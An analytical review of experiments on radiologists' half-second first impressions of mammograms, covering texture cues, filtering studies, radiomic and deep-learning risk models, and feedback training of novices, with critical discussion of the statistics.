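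Raat and colleagues list similar above-chance results for prostate images and for breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The effect therefore occurs with more than one type of image, although most of the detailed work is on ordinary mammograms.

### Mammograms with no visible cancer

Researchers can also rule out lucky glimpses of a lump by using images that don't contain one. Some of these images show the contralateral breast, the one opposite the breast with cancer. Karla Evans and others reported in 2016 that radiologists could tell such breasts from those of healthy women at better than chance. Other images are prior mammograms, taken at an earlier screening before anyone had diagnosed the cancer.

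Brennan and colleagues tested both with 23 breast specialists, who saw 200 mammograms in random order, 40 from each of five groups. Each image showed a single breast, so nobody could go by a difference between left and right. The normal mammograms came from women who were still free of cancer two years later. The AUCs below measure how well the readers told each of the other groups from the normal one. (The paper's text gives the medians for the two middle groups the other way round, but the individual readers' scores give the values here.)

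| Group of 40 mammograms | Median AUC | Lowest and highest reader |
|---|---|---|
| Breast with cancer | 0.813 | 0.654 to 0.918 |
| Prior mammogram, with signs visible in hindsight | 0.648 | 0.476 to 0.746 |
| Contralateral breast | 0.642 | 0.479 to 0.729 |
| Prior mammogram, with no visible signs | 0.555 | 0.450 to 0.674 |

The last result is the most surprising and by far the smallest. Pairing each of 40 priors with each of 40 normal mammograms gives 1,600 pairs. Someone guessing would rate the prior as more abnormal in about 800 of them, and the median reader did so in 888.

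Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on these priors, and Brennan and colleagues describe all twenty as having shown the ability. Most of the individual scores are too weak to support that. With only 80 images, a person who guesses will score between about 0.37 and 0.63 nineteen times in twenty, and only two readers scored above that range. The evidence comes from the group as a whole, because 20 of 23 readers would be very unlikely to score above 0.5 if they were all guessing independently.

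However, the readers all saw the same images. If the 40 priors happened to look a little odder than the 40 normal mammograms for a reason unrelated to cancer, nearly every reader would have scored above 0.5. The statistical test treats the readers, but not the images, as a sample from a larger population. So the result is better evidence of how other radiologists would do with this set than of how they would do with a new one.

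Brennan and colleagues checked whether a few unusual images were responsible. The effect remained when they left out the two priors with the highest ratings, but in a further analysis it was no longer statistically significant once they had left out ten. This is a harsh test, because they removed the most suspicious-looking priors but kept even the suspicious-looking normal images. They also checked that the groups did not differ significantly in density, the amount of tissue that shows up white on a mammogram.

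They also checked whether large lesions, or lesions near the centre of the screen, led to higher ratings, as one would expect if radiologists were catching sight of them. They found neither effect, but this analysis used the average ratings of their two best readers, and with 40 images in a group it could easily have missed a modest one.

#### Three years before diagnosis

Evans, Culpan and Wolfe used mammograms taken three years before the diagnosis. They mixed 58 of these images, from 35 women, with 58 normal ones. This time each image showed both breasts. The readers were 21 American radiologists, nine British radiologists and eleven British radiographers, who are not doctors but have trained to read mammograms.

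The three groups had almost identical scores, with a d' of 0.21 or 0.22 and an AUC of 0.53 or 0.54. Since the radiographers did as well as the doctors, the ability probably comes from looking at mammograms rather than from wider medical knowledge. Readers who had read more mammograms in the past year tended to do better, but years of experience made no difference.

These scores are tiny. In the 2013 experiment, untrained people had a d' of about 0.25 on images that did contain abnormalities, and the researchers counted that as chance. Both conclusions can be right, because whether a score differs reliably from zero depends on how much people vary as well as on the average. But the comparison shows how little the experts were getting from the priors.

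In a fourth experiment, Evans and colleagues mixed the priors with mammograms that contained visible cancers, which is closer to what radiologists see at work. Eighteen American radiologists recognised the visible cancers with a d' of 0.88 but could not tell the priors from normal mammograms (AUC 0.48). The researchers then picked out the six who did only breast imaging and read 6,000 to 8,000 mammograms a year. These six had a d' of 1 on the priors, nearly as high as their 1.14 on visible cancers.

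An average d' of 1 for the six looks too good. The average on the priors for all 18 was 0.13, so if six of them averaged 1, the other twelve must have averaged about −0.3, which means they would have rated the women who later developed cancer as *more* normal than the women who did not. It is hard to see why less busy radiologists would get the answer backwards, so luck probably contributed to the split. Evans and colleagues note that they chose the six after seeing the data, and say they would like the test repeated with readers chosen in advance.

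They also suggest that Brennan and colleagues did find an effect in a mixed set because of their readers' experience. That may be part of the reason, but not all of Brennan's 23 readers were very busy specialists, since five read fewer than 60 mammograms a week.

### More time and a second look

Half a second suits these experiments because it leaves little time to search. But the impression might fade once a radiologist starts to look properly, or become stronger with more time. Raat and colleagues compared 16 radiologists who saw mammograms for half a second with 11 others who could look for as long as they liked. They told the second group to go by their gut feeling and not to search. That group took about five and a half seconds per image, far less than they would spend on a real case.

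More time made no consistent difference. The second group had a higher d' but not a reliably higher AUC. The comparison is rough, because the groups were made up of different people and the first group saw both breasts while the second saw only one. It still suggests that the impression persists with longer viewing, and that a few extra seconds do not make a weak impression of a prior strong.

Raat and colleagues also tested 23 psychology students, who scored at chance overall, however long they looked. The students rated the priors as more normal than the normal mammograms. The researchers then noticed that they had accidentally chosen priors that were less dense than the normal mammograms, and they think the students took dense or complicated-looking tissue as a bad sign. The radiologists rated the same priors as more abnormal, so they must have been using some other cue, at least in part.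 With effects this small, an unintended difference between two sets of mammograms could create or hide a result.

Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, asked whether a radiologist has the same impression of the same image twice. Thirty-nine readers each rated 160 mammograms after half-second views, then rated them again about seven weeks later. The images came from the same groups as Brennan's, except that contralateral breasts were left out. The two papers describe these groups so similarly that the images are probably the same, in which case this study repeats Brennan's with new readers but images of the same women.

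The average AUCs were about 0.73 for cancers and 0.60 for priors with visible signs. For priors without visible signs, they were 0.54 in the first round and 0.59 in the second. Readers who did well in the first round tended to do well in the second, though much less consistently on priors without visible signs than on cancers.

Their ratings of individual images were much less stable. Gandomkar and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if both ratings of every image are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than ratings of two different images. The median reader scored 0.52, and only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, the minimum researchers often require to call a measurement reliable. Agreement between different readers was lower, at 0.31.

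The average of all 39 readers' ratings, however, had a correlation of 0.96 between the two rounds. Averaging cancels out most of the noise, and readers who agree at 0.31 would be expected to produce a figure around 0.95. The images must therefore differ in some lasting way that radiologists respond to, even though each of them picks it up unreliably. This difference need not be related to cancer, since 39 people's average rating of how white an image looks would be stable too. The evidence linking it to cancer comes from the AUCs, and that evidence is thin for priors without visible signs. When Gandomkar and colleagues left out the ten such priors with the highest average ratings, the median AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.50.

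Radiologists' first impressions of mammograms are much less accurate than chick sexers' judgments, and a radiologist who trusted hers would often be wrong. The cues she uses may be hard to describe partly because she doesn't use them consistently.

### Do radiologists know where the abnormality is?

The 2013 experiment is the main evidence that radiologists can sense an abnormality without locating it. The low score suggests that they did not reliably know even which breast to click on, because clicking at random within the correct breast would have hit the lump about twice as often as chance. But a click just beside the lump counted as a miss, so a radiologist who knew roughly where it was could have scored no better than one who had no idea. The radiologists also had to remember the position and mark it on an empty outline, which would have made a vague idea of the place even less precise.

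Ann Carrigan, Susan Wardle and Anina Rich looked for rough knowledge of this kind in *Finding cancer in mammograms*. They showed 12 radiologists mammograms of single breasts for either a quarter of a second or a full second. Half of the mammograms contained a mass. The radiologists said whether each image was normal or contained a mass, then clicked where they thought the mass was. The researchers counted hits and misses, measured how far each wrong click was from the edge of the mass, and did a second count in which a click close to the mass also counted as a hit.

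In one low-density image, eight radiologists missed the mass, but the researchers think these radiologists may have had some information about its location, based on where they clicked. In a high-density image, four radiologists clicked near the mass but not on it, and another three had a definite but wrong location in mind, clicking on a harmless feature that looked like a mass.

These examples favour Kundel and Nodine's view that a first glance guides the eyes. Evans and colleagues accept that it does so in some cases, but argue that there are two kinds of first impression. Brennan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a kitchen, where you know roughly where to look for the toaster after one glance, and a bookshelf. You may see at a glance that the shelf holds textbooks, and so is unlikely to have a romance on it, but you still don't know where any particular book is.

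The timescales also differ. Raat and colleagues note that Kundel's first stage lasts about a second. In that time a radiologist can also direct her attention to quite a few specific spots, so the first second probably contains both kinds of impression.

The best evidence that radiologists can sense an abnormality without locating it comes from mammograms with no visible cancer, where there is no lesion for them to find. Images of the contralateral breast are stronger evidence than prior mammograms. The AUC is higher for the contralateral breast, and experienced radiologists who looked back at the prior mammograms and reported "no visible signs" could also have missed a faint local sign.

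Even so, this kind of impression cannot explain everything that radiologists see in half a second. In Brennan's experiment, the AUC was 0.142 above chance for the contralateral breast and 0.313 above chance for the breast with cancer. If the tissue in both breasts looks equally abnormal, that general appearance accounts for less than half of the radiologists' success with visible cancers. Much of the rest probably comes from seeing the cancer itself, which they may sometimes glimpse well enough to point to.

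The priors are harder to interpret. Radiologists did better on those with signs visible in hindsight (0.648) than on those without (0.555), which could mean they were glimpsing the signs. But the women with visible signs may also have had more widespread changes in the breast by then.

The experiments also do not show that these radiologists were unable to locate the cue that made an image look abnormal, because the experimenters asked them to point to the cancer, which may be in a different place. If the cue is a texture that runs through the whole breast, a radiologist who fails to click on the lump may still have found the cue. A contralateral breast has no cancer to click on, but one part of the image may still matter more than the rest. Nobody in these experiments asked the radiologists to point to that part. To find it, researchers have to change the images or cut them up and see when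 the impression disappears.

### Using the impression in screening

None of these researchers proposes diagnosing patients in half a second. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and that a radiologist relies only on a first impression with a d' of 1. If she has no bias towards "normal" or "abnormal", she will flag three or four of the five women with cancer and about 308 healthy women.

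Evans and colleagues suggest using the impression as a risk factor, like breast density, which can change how often a woman comes for screening but is never a reason to treat her. Brennan and colleagues suggest recording a half-second impression before the radiologist reads the mammogram in the usual way. If the mammogram seemed abnormal at first but the radiologist found nothing in the full reading, a second radiologist could look at it.

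Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that the impression is not reliable enough for clinical use, but they found that a strong impression of abnormality is worth taking seriously. Among the 20 mammograms that a reader rated most abnormal in a session, an average of 11 contained cancer and only two were normal, whereas random selection would have given five of each. Low ratings did not help rule out cancer, because the 20 lowest-rated mammograms included about five cancers and four normal cases.

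Even a high rating may be a less useful warning in a clinic. Three-quarters of the images in that experiment came from women who had cancer or would develop it, and the normal images included no benign lumps or cysts. Radiologists see many of these in ordinary practice, and a harmless lump may give much the same first impression as a dangerous one.

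## What in the mammogram carries the first impression

In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) altered mammograms to look for the cue behind the half-second impression. Their four experiments with 49 breast specialists used mammograms of 120 pairs of breasts, half of which showed an abnormality. They chose subtle masses and tissue distortions, averaging 18 mm across, and left out calcifications because showing that people can spot a bright white speck would be less interesting. As in earlier experiments, the radiologists could not reliably click on the lesion.

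### Mismatched breasts and single breasts

A woman's two breasts usually look much alike, and a difference between them can be a sign of cancer. Radiologists' first impressions may therefore come just from noticing that the two sides don't match. To test this, Evans and colleagues showed 14 radiologists some pairs in which the two breasts came from different women, so that even the normal pairs did not match.

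When both breasts came from the same woman, the radiologists had a d' of 1.14. When a breast with a lesion appeared beside a healthy woman's breast, their d' fell to 0.66. They could still do the task, so they did not depend on symmetry, though it may have helped. The mismatched normal pairs may also have looked odd and caused false alarms.

The result for a third kind of pair, which showed the breast with a lesion beside the contralateral breast of a different cancer patient, is harder to explain. If contralateral breasts look slightly abnormal, these pairs should have been the easier of the two mismatched kinds, because both images would look abnormal. Instead, d' was lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.66 for the other mismatched kind. The difference was not statistically significant, and there were only 20 abnormal pairs of each kind, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the signal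 were present in both breasts.

Showing one breast at a time is a simpler way to remove symmetry. Fifteen radiologists saw 40 breasts with a lesion, 40 contralateral breasts and 40 normal ones. Their d' for breasts with a lesion was 1.16, as high as for matching pairs, so they did not need to compare left with right. For contralateral breasts it was 0.59, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, close to the 0.642 that Brennan and colleagues later found with other readers and images.

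d' stayed a little above 1 when Evans and colleagues showed a single breast but not when they disrupted symmetry, although they write in their discussion that it did in both cases.

### Coarse and fine detail

The third experiment was about spatial frequency. Any image can be built by adding patterns of light and dark stripes. Wide stripes make up the coarse layout, such as the outline of the breast and its large pale areas, while narrow stripes make up the edges and thin strands. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of light-dark pairs, or cycles, in a given width. Vision researchers measure it in cycles per degree of the visual field, and one degree was about a centimetre on these radiologists' screen.

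Evans and colleagues used a low-pass filter to make a blurred version of each mammogram. It removed everything above 2 cycles per degree, so no pair of light and dark stripes was narrower than 5 mm on the screen. They also used a high-pass filter to make a fine-detail version, which showed edges and threads on a fairly even background. This filter removed everything below 6 cycles per degree, so no pair was wider than about 1.7 mm.

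Nine radiologists had a d' of 1.06 on the original images, 0.97 on the fine-detail images and 0.26 on the blurred ones. If they had no bias towards either answer, they would get about 70, 69 and 55 images in 100 right. The coarse layout alone was therefore almost useless to them, and removing it barely lowered their accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because people who glimpse an ordinary scene often take in its coarse layout first.

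However, all the abnormal mammograms in this experiment contained a lesion. Lesions can have sharp edges and fine spikes, which blurring also removes, so the useful detail may have been in the lesion instead of the surrounding tissue. Evans and colleagues argue against this because the radiologists could not locate the lesion even in the fine-detail images. But a radiologist might glimpse some spikes and not remember where they were.

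Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, included images with no visible lesion, taken up to three years before diagnosis. They also brightened the filtered images and adjusted their contrast, because high-pass filtering makes images faint, which may have slightly reduced the radiologists' accuracy in the 2016 study. The 34 radiologists in the 2023 study did better on the earlier mammograms when the filter removed everything below 0.5 or 1.5 cycles per degree, but worse overall when it removed everything below 1 or 2.

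This pattern is strange, because a cut at 1.5 removes everything that a cut at 1 does, and a cut at 2 is much milder than the cut at 6 that did little harm in 2016. Some of the pattern is probably chance, since each filter had between 13 and 21 readers and there were only 20 priors. The results somewhat support the idea that early signs lie in fine detail, but the exact cut-offs need to be replicated.

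### Patches of tissue without a lesion

In the last experiment, Evans and colleagues showed eleven radiologists 200 square patches cut from the mammograms. Each patch covered about an eighth of a breast. A quarter of the patches contained a lesion, a quarter came from elsewhere in a breast with a lesion, a quarter from the opposite breast to one with a lesion, and a quarter from healthy women.

The d' was 1.47 for patches with a lesion, 0.33 for lesion-free patches from the same breast and 0.40 for patches from the other breast. The two lower scores were reliably above zero. The score for lesion-free patches from the same breast was no higher than the score for the other breast, although it should have been if radiologists were picking up changes that spread outwards from the lesion.

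These faint signals might add up to the impression that a whole breast gives. Suppose that a radiologist gets a separate impression from each of eight patches and adds them together. The average difference between abnormal and normal breasts becomes eight times as large. The random variation grows too, but only by the square root of 8, or about 2.83, because chance highs in some patches cancel chance lows in others. So

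d'(whole breast) = 8 × d'(patch) ÷ √8 = √8 × d'(patch)

which gives 0.93 for a patch d' of 0.33 and 1.13 for a patch d' of 0.40. Evans and colleagues point out that this is close to the scores for whole breasts, which were between 1.06 and 1.16 when the images were intact and the pairs matched.

The sum assumes that all eight patches are equally informative and that their random variation is independent. It also assumes that in half a second a radiologist takes in each of eight patches as well as she would a single one. This is doubtful, because she could look straight at a single patch, but most of a whole breast falls in her peripheral vision, which is poor at fine detail.

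A bigger problem with the comparison is that the whole breasts scoring between 1.06 and 1.16 contained a lesion, while the summed patches did not. Whole contralateral breasts are a fairer match. For those, the patches predict a d' of 1.13, but the radiologists in the second experiment scored only 0.59, about what they would get from two independent patches.

A likely reason is that different parts of one breast look alike. If one patch of a healthy breast looks bad, its neighbours probably do too, so seeing them adds little. When the impressions of any two patches from a breast correlate at r, the multiplier is √(8/(1 + 7r)) instead of √8. A correlation of about 0.4 would bring the prediction down to roughly 0.59. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may not be entirely independent, but by this estimate the overlap is large. The patch results are good evidence that some of the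 signal is spread through the breast, but they don't show that this spread-out signal accounts for the whole impression when a lesion is also visible.

### Why density is not enough

Breast density is an obvious candidate for a cue spread over the whole image, since women with dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer. Two of the researchers, both practising radiologists, rated each image's density on a four-point scale. The team then calculated the d' someone would achieve by calling the denser images abnormal.

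For matching pairs, density alone would have given a d' of 0.18, far below the radiologists' 1.14. For the two kinds of mismatched pair, it would have given 0.47 and 0.34, and the radiologists' scores of 0.66 and 0.40 were not significantly better. Density could also have produced a score about as high as theirs for contralateral breasts. Density therefore can't fully explain the scores for breasts with a lesion, but it could explain the weaker effects.

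The correlations are more convincing. If radiologists were judging density, they should have rated dense images as more abnormal, but the correlation between density and abnormality ratings was only 0.02 in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second. The density ratings were rough, since the two raters' scores correlated at between 0.36 and 0.56. But with the two scores averaged, that much disagreement would weaken a real correlation by about a quarter at most, which is not enough to hide a strong one. Density ratings also didn't help tell the small patches apart. In the experiment by Raat and colleagues, the priors that looked worse to radiologists were less dense, which also counts against density.

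Evans and colleagues still caution that a larger experiment, in which the same people rated both density and abnormality, might find a relationship between the two. They also tested only the usual measure of density, in which radiologists give the whole image one of four grades. Two breasts with the same grade can look different, because the white tissue may form fine threads in one and solid sheets in the other. These tests therefore don't rule out a cue that depends on how the tissue is arranged.

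### Texture statistics

Evans and colleagues propose that such a cue is a property of texture. You can tell corduroy from denim across a room without picking out any one thread. You go by something like a statistic, such as how much the brightness varies, how wide the ridges are or which way most of them run. Two pieces of corduroy share these statistics even though their individual threads don't match. In the same way, an experienced radiologist may have learned which textures tend to go with cancer.

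The proposal draws on a theory that vision has two pathways. A selective pathway recognises one or very few objects at a time. A non-selective pathway takes in summaries of the whole scene, such as the average size of the objects or the average slant of the lines. It lets you see that a scene is a forest before you have recognised a single tree. An average doesn't include a location, which would explain why radiologists sense that a breast looks wrong but can't say where.

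A statistic spread over the image, in both breasts and in fine detail, could also come from the X-ray equipment. For example, if most of the cancer cases came from one machine and most of the normal cases from another, the images might differ in grain. But the radiologists were told the right answer only in a few practice trials, so they could hardly have learned to use this difference during the experiment. They would have had to believe already that grainy images look abnormal.

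"Texture statistic" describes a kind of cue without specifying which one. Biederman and Shiffrar could tell novice chick sexers to look for something round like a watermelon, but nobody can yet give an equivalent instruction for mammograms. Raat (2023), in *Getting the gist of it*, describes the visual properties behind the impression as "largely unknown".

### Calculating the impression from texture

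A computer can measure many texture statistics in a mammogram and test which ones predict the first impression. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, collected ratings of 4,191 mammograms, each shown for half a second, from 13 readers who had done especially well in an earlier experiment. They averaged the ratings for each image, then kept the quarter rated most abnormal and the quarter rated most normal.

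The researchers calculated 130 numbers for each image. Twenty describe the spread of grey levels, such as the average and the range. The other 110 come from tables that count how often each pair of grey levels occurs in pixels a set distance apart, from 1 to 11 pixels. The paired pixels match more often in a smooth image than in a streaky one. The researchers trained a model on these numbers to tell the two quarters apart, testing it each time on images it had not seen. They also trained separate models for different groups of women.

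| Mammograms | Number | In the most abnormal-looking quarter | In the most normal-looking quarter | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 923 | 59% | 8% | 0.69 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with signs that warranted recall | 375 | 31% | 21% | 0.75 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with fainter signs | 308 | 19% | 22% | 0.84 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with no visible signs | 755 | 12% | 29% | 0.83 |
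| Normal | 1,409 | 11% | 35% | 0.82 |

The AUCs measure how well the model predicted the readers' ratings, not how well it predicted cancer. They would also be lower if the researchers had kept the half of the images with middling ratings, which are harder to sort.

Every woman in the normal group was still free of cancer two years later, yet the model predicted, with an AUC of 0.82, which of their mammograms looked abnormal to radiologists. So it found properties that make a mammogram look abnormal to radiologists, whether or not they are right. These may not be the properties that make radiologists better than chance.

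The model did worst on mammograms with cancer. Siviengphanom and colleagues suggest this is because few of those images looked normal, so the model had little to learn from. Another explanation may be that readers sometimes glimpsed the lesion itself, which statistics of the whole image would largely miss.

The percentages are also evidence of how much radiologists can detect before visible signs appear. Priors with no visible signs were hardly more likely than normal mammograms to be in the most abnormal-looking quarter. They were less likely to be in the most normal-looking quarter (29% compared with 35%), and with this many images the difference is probably not due to chance. The effect therefore appears again in a much larger set, but it is still very small, even though the readers were among the best.

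Five kinds of measurement contributed most to predicting the ratings. One of them, cluster shade, measures how lopsided the table of pixel pairs is. The other four (standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and range) depend only on how many pixels have each grey level. Shuffling all the pixels in the breast would not change these four, so they cannot capture fine detail.

Siviengphanom and colleagues suggest that a narrow range of greys may make an image look abnormal. This is the closest thing so far to a cue described in words anyone can understand. But it fits poorly with the filtering experiment, in which radiologists did nearly as well after the filter had removed the broad differences between light and dark areas. The range of greys may only be correlated with whatever radiologists respond to. Researchers could test this by widening or narrowing the range in the same mammogram and seeing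 whether the ratings change.

Texture also seems to affect ordinary reading. Siviengphanom, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Model Based on Global Mammographic Radiomic Features*, used 34 such measurements to predict which normal cases a group of 137 trainees most often mistook for cancer, with an AUC of 0.75. Density grades would have helped little, because dense cases were no harder for the trainees than fatty ones.

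### Networks that find or predict cancer

Deep networks learn their own measurements from the images, so they might detect the radiologists' cue without anyone having to guess it. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, tested a network trained first to recognise lesions in small patches and then to judge whole mammograms. On 80 cases, 20 of them with cancer, the network had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the average half-second rating of 53 radiologists. A model that combined the two reached 0.88.

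The researchers conclude that the first impression contains information that the network missed. This is plausible, although the set is small and the margins of error overlap. The result doesn't show that the missing information was texture, because two judges who look for the same lesions will usually do better together than apart if they make different mistakes. Individual radiologists' ratings also helped the network less than the average of all 53 did. The ratings of 34 radiologists improved its score when added individually, and those of the other 19 did not.

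Other networks predict cancer that doctors have not yet found, which is closer to what radiologists do with priors. The best known is Mirai, which Yala and colleagues published in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine* (2022), a literature review, describes its four parts. The first turns each of the four standard views of the breasts into a list of numbers, and the second combines the four lists into one. The third estimates risk factors such as age and family history from the images if the clinic has not supplied them. The fourth uses the combined list and the risk factors to estimate the woman's risk of cancer over the next five years.

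Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) report in *AsymMirai* that Mirai predicts cancer better than the standard clinical risk models, but they call it a black box and knew of no earlier explanation of how it reaches its predictions. They suspected that it relied on differences between the left and right breasts. To test this, they kept the first part of Mirai, which processes the images, and replaced the rest with a simple step that compares matching places in the two breasts. The new network, AsymMirai, calculates risk from these differences alone. According to Diagnostic Imaging, its AUCs were comparable to Mirai's.

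Mirai may not work by comparing left with right as AsymMirai does, because two networks can be equally accurate and use different cues. AsymMirai also can't be using quite the same signal as radiologists, because it needs two breasts to compare and radiologists did just as well with one. A mammogram may well contain several cues to later cancer, some in the texture of each breast and some in the contrast between them. In the RSNA's *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*, Donnelly said that people had previously used left-right differences only to detect cancer, not to predict it.

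AsymMirai can show a doctor where the two breasts differ most, but it also leaves unexplained what the difference is. It compares two lists of numbers from the part of Mirai that Donnelly and colleagues left unchanged, and the comparison does not reveal what those numbers measure.

More recent networks do not remove this difficulty. *STA-Risk* (2025) describes one that also uses changes in the differences between a woman's breasts from one screening to the next, whereas Mirai uses only a single examination. *Mammo-FM* (2025) presents a version of AsymMirai that is trained partly to reproduce Mirai's five-year predictions. Because of that training, any agreement between the two is weak evidence that Mirai itself compares left with right.

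Researchers could test directly whether Mirai uses the radiologists' cue by giving it mammograms that radiologists have rated after half a second, and checking whether it gives high risks to the ones that looked bad to them. The ratings would have to be averages over many readers, because Gandomkar and colleagues found that individual readers agree poorly. Even a close match could arise from two different cues that tend to occur in the same women. To separate them, researchers could give Mirai the tests that Evans and colleagues gave to people, with blurred images, fine-detail images and breasts from different women. If blurring ruined the radiologists' judgements but not Mirai's predictions, the two could not be relying on the same cue.

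## Training people and pigeons with right-or-wrong feedback alone

Nobody can yet describe the cue that makes a mammogram look abnormal at a glance, so instructors can't explain it to trainees. Radiologists presumably learn it from the thousands of mammograms they read, but they also study textbooks and discuss cases with colleagues. To test whether examples and feedback are enough, researchers have to train people who know nothing about mammograms and control what information they receive.

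### Nine sessions of mammograms

In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained 15 adults with no medical training to judge mammograms online. Four others dropped out. The trainees saw 720 mammograms of single breasts in each of nine sessions, about 6,500 in total. They rated each one from 0 (normal) to 100 (abnormal), and the only feedback was the right answer. At first they could look at each image for up to two and a half seconds, but the limit fell as they improved. By the fourth session, every trainee's limit averaged less than 0.6 seconds.

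Of the training mammograms, 40% were normal and 30% showed an obvious or subtle cancer. The other 30% came from women with cancer but had no visible lesion, because they showed the opposite breast or were taken one to six years before visible signs appeared.

The trainees took the same test before training, right after the last session and again 7 to 10 days later. They saw 200 mammograms that were not used in training, each for half a second, and got no feedback. The table gives the averages for all 15 trainees. I calculated the hits and false alarms from the average d' and criterion, so they are approximate.

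| | Before training | After the last session | 7 to 10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| d' | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Hits (of 100 abnormal) | 57 | 71 | 66 |
| False alarms (of 100 normal) | 46 | 57 | 56 |

Twelve of the 15 had a higher d' after training, but the average rise was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The clearest effect was that people said "abnormal" more often. Since 60% of the training mammograms were abnormal, feedback would reward this habit even in someone who couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The habit also makes the rise in d' harder to interpret. AUC, the safer measure here, barely changed. Raat and colleagues give more weight to d' because they had told the trainees to treat 50 as the dividing line.

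When the researchers then looked at individuals, d' tended to rise over the nine training sessions in nine trainees, whom they call learners, and to fall in the other six. The learners' d' on the test rose by a statistically significant 0.21, but a week later it was only 0.07 above its starting value.

Splitting people by their progress could make one group appear to improve by luck alone. The researchers tested this by simulating groups of people who guessed at random and splitting them in the same way, and neither half improved. But the simulation doesn't account for people performing better on some days than others. Trainees took the first test on the first day of training and the second on the last day. Someone who was simply more alert on the last day would count as a learner and also do better on the second test, but that advantage would be gone a week later. The study had no comparison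 group that took the tests without training, which would have helped.

#### Mammograms without a lesion

The learners' improvement did not differ reliably between kinds of mammogram, so they probably also improved on those without a lesion. After training, their d' was 0.57 on these and averaged 0.43 over the three kinds (obvious, subtle and no lesion), so the two kinds with lesions must have averaged about 0.36. This is odd, because Raat and colleagues also say that people did best on visible lesions. That fits the averages only if the learners did well on obvious cancers and hardly recognised the subtle ones.

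The researchers point out that 0.57 is close to the 0.59 radiologists have scored on contralateral breasts and above the 0.21 they have scored on prior mammograms. But the radiologists saw different images, and the learners were already better than chance on mammograms without a lesion before any training.

The images may also have been flawed. The normal mammograms and the images of contralateral breasts came from one database, but the priors came from another, which the researchers built with a hospital in York. If the York images differed in grain or contrast, participants could well have learned to spot that difference over thousands of rounds of feedback. A separate score for contralateral breasts would therefore be more convincing than the combined one.

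Raat and colleagues take the forgetting as a sign that the trainees' vision had adjusted to the texture of mammograms and needed regular practice to stay adjusted. If the trainees had found a simple strategy, such as looking for one particular feature, they should have remembered it a week later. This interpretation fits the earlier finding that recent reading matters more to radiologists' first impressions than years of experience. But the argument is indirect, and the researchers do not report asking the trainees what they were using. They call the learning "implicit" only because nobody told the trainees which features to use, and they do not claim that the trainees were unaware of those features.

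#### A network on the same images

The researchers also gave the mammograms to a lesion-detection neural network that Wu and colleagues had published in 2019. On the test images, its AUC was 0.84 for obvious cancers, 0.70 for subtle ones and 0.505, about chance, for mammograms without a lesion. Raat and colleagues conclude that people can learn to detect a signal that the best networks still miss.

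This conclusion is too strong, even for 2023. A second version of the network, which also used maps of suspicious small patches, had an AUC of 0.68 on the mammograms without a lesion. If we assume bell curves of equal width, the learners' d' of 0.57 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, so this version did at least as well as the learners. A network designed to detect lesions should also give a low score to a breast without one. The comparison also leaves out networks that predict risk, such as Mirai.

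### Visible cancers and where trainees looked

People learn much more from feedback when there is something to see. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, trained 14 people to tell cancers from harmless abnormalities. (Here "deep learning" means the way people learn from labelled examples, and no neural network was involved.) Every mammogram contained one suspicious area, either a mass or a cluster of microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium that show up white. The trainees could look for as long as they liked, and they heard a sound only if they were right.

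Participants trained until their d' had stayed at 1.35 or above for three consecutive blocks of 48 trials. This took 24.7 blocks on average, or nearly 1,200 trials. (Raat and colleagues give about 600, which seems to be a mistake.) Everyone who finished also did better on mammograms that Hegdé had kept out of the training, and the method produced d' values of 2.5 to 3 at best. However, people could finish only by reaching the required level, so every finisher counts as a success. Three people left this experiment early, and Hegdé says that those who dropped out had not reached that level.

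He also recorded the trainees' eye movements. Before training, they looked mostly at whatever stood out. Afterwards, their last small eye movement before answering tended to land in the area that radiologists had marked, although nobody had shown them that area. Three of the trainees also had to click on the cancer, and their clicks moved closer to it with training.

So people can learn where a cue is from feedback that never mentions its location. In *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets* (Branch, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), people who had trained only to say whether a scene contained a camouflaged object could also point to it, even after seeing the scene for a twentieth of a second. If radiologists can't locate what makes a mammogram look abnormal, the reason is probably the cue itself rather than a lack of teaching about where to look.

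### Did anyone ask the trainees?

Hegdé asked some trainees to point, but he doesn't report asking any of them to describe what they had learned. He did try a method that needs no description, in which four people who had trained in a later experiment rated how different the two mammogram fragments in each pair looked. Three people's ratings corresponded to the physical differences between the fragments, which suggests that they had learned similar patterns. But they rated the fragments in sets of only four, and the method does not reveal what the patterns were.

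In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023) trained 20 students to sort microscope images of skin into normal tissue and four kinds of disease. Training took about 45 minutes. After each answer the program also highlighted the diseased area, so the students weren't learning from right-or-wrong feedback alone.

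The students then saw 288 images for half a second each and judged whether each was normal or abnormal. Their d' was 1.06, and it was nearly as high (1.03) for images they had never seen before. Nobody tested the students before training, so it is unclear how much of this ability came from the training, since some diseased skin may look abnormal even to untrained people.

After each answer, the students said whether they had known or guessed. They called 45% of their answers guesses, but even on these their d' was 0.68, compared with 1.44 on those they said they knew. Students who had learned to recognise normal tissue quickly did better on the answers they "knew", but not on their guesses. DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that there are at least two signals, one conscious and one not. They think the conscious one comes from comparing the image with a mental template of normal tissue, as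 Kundel and Nodine had proposed.

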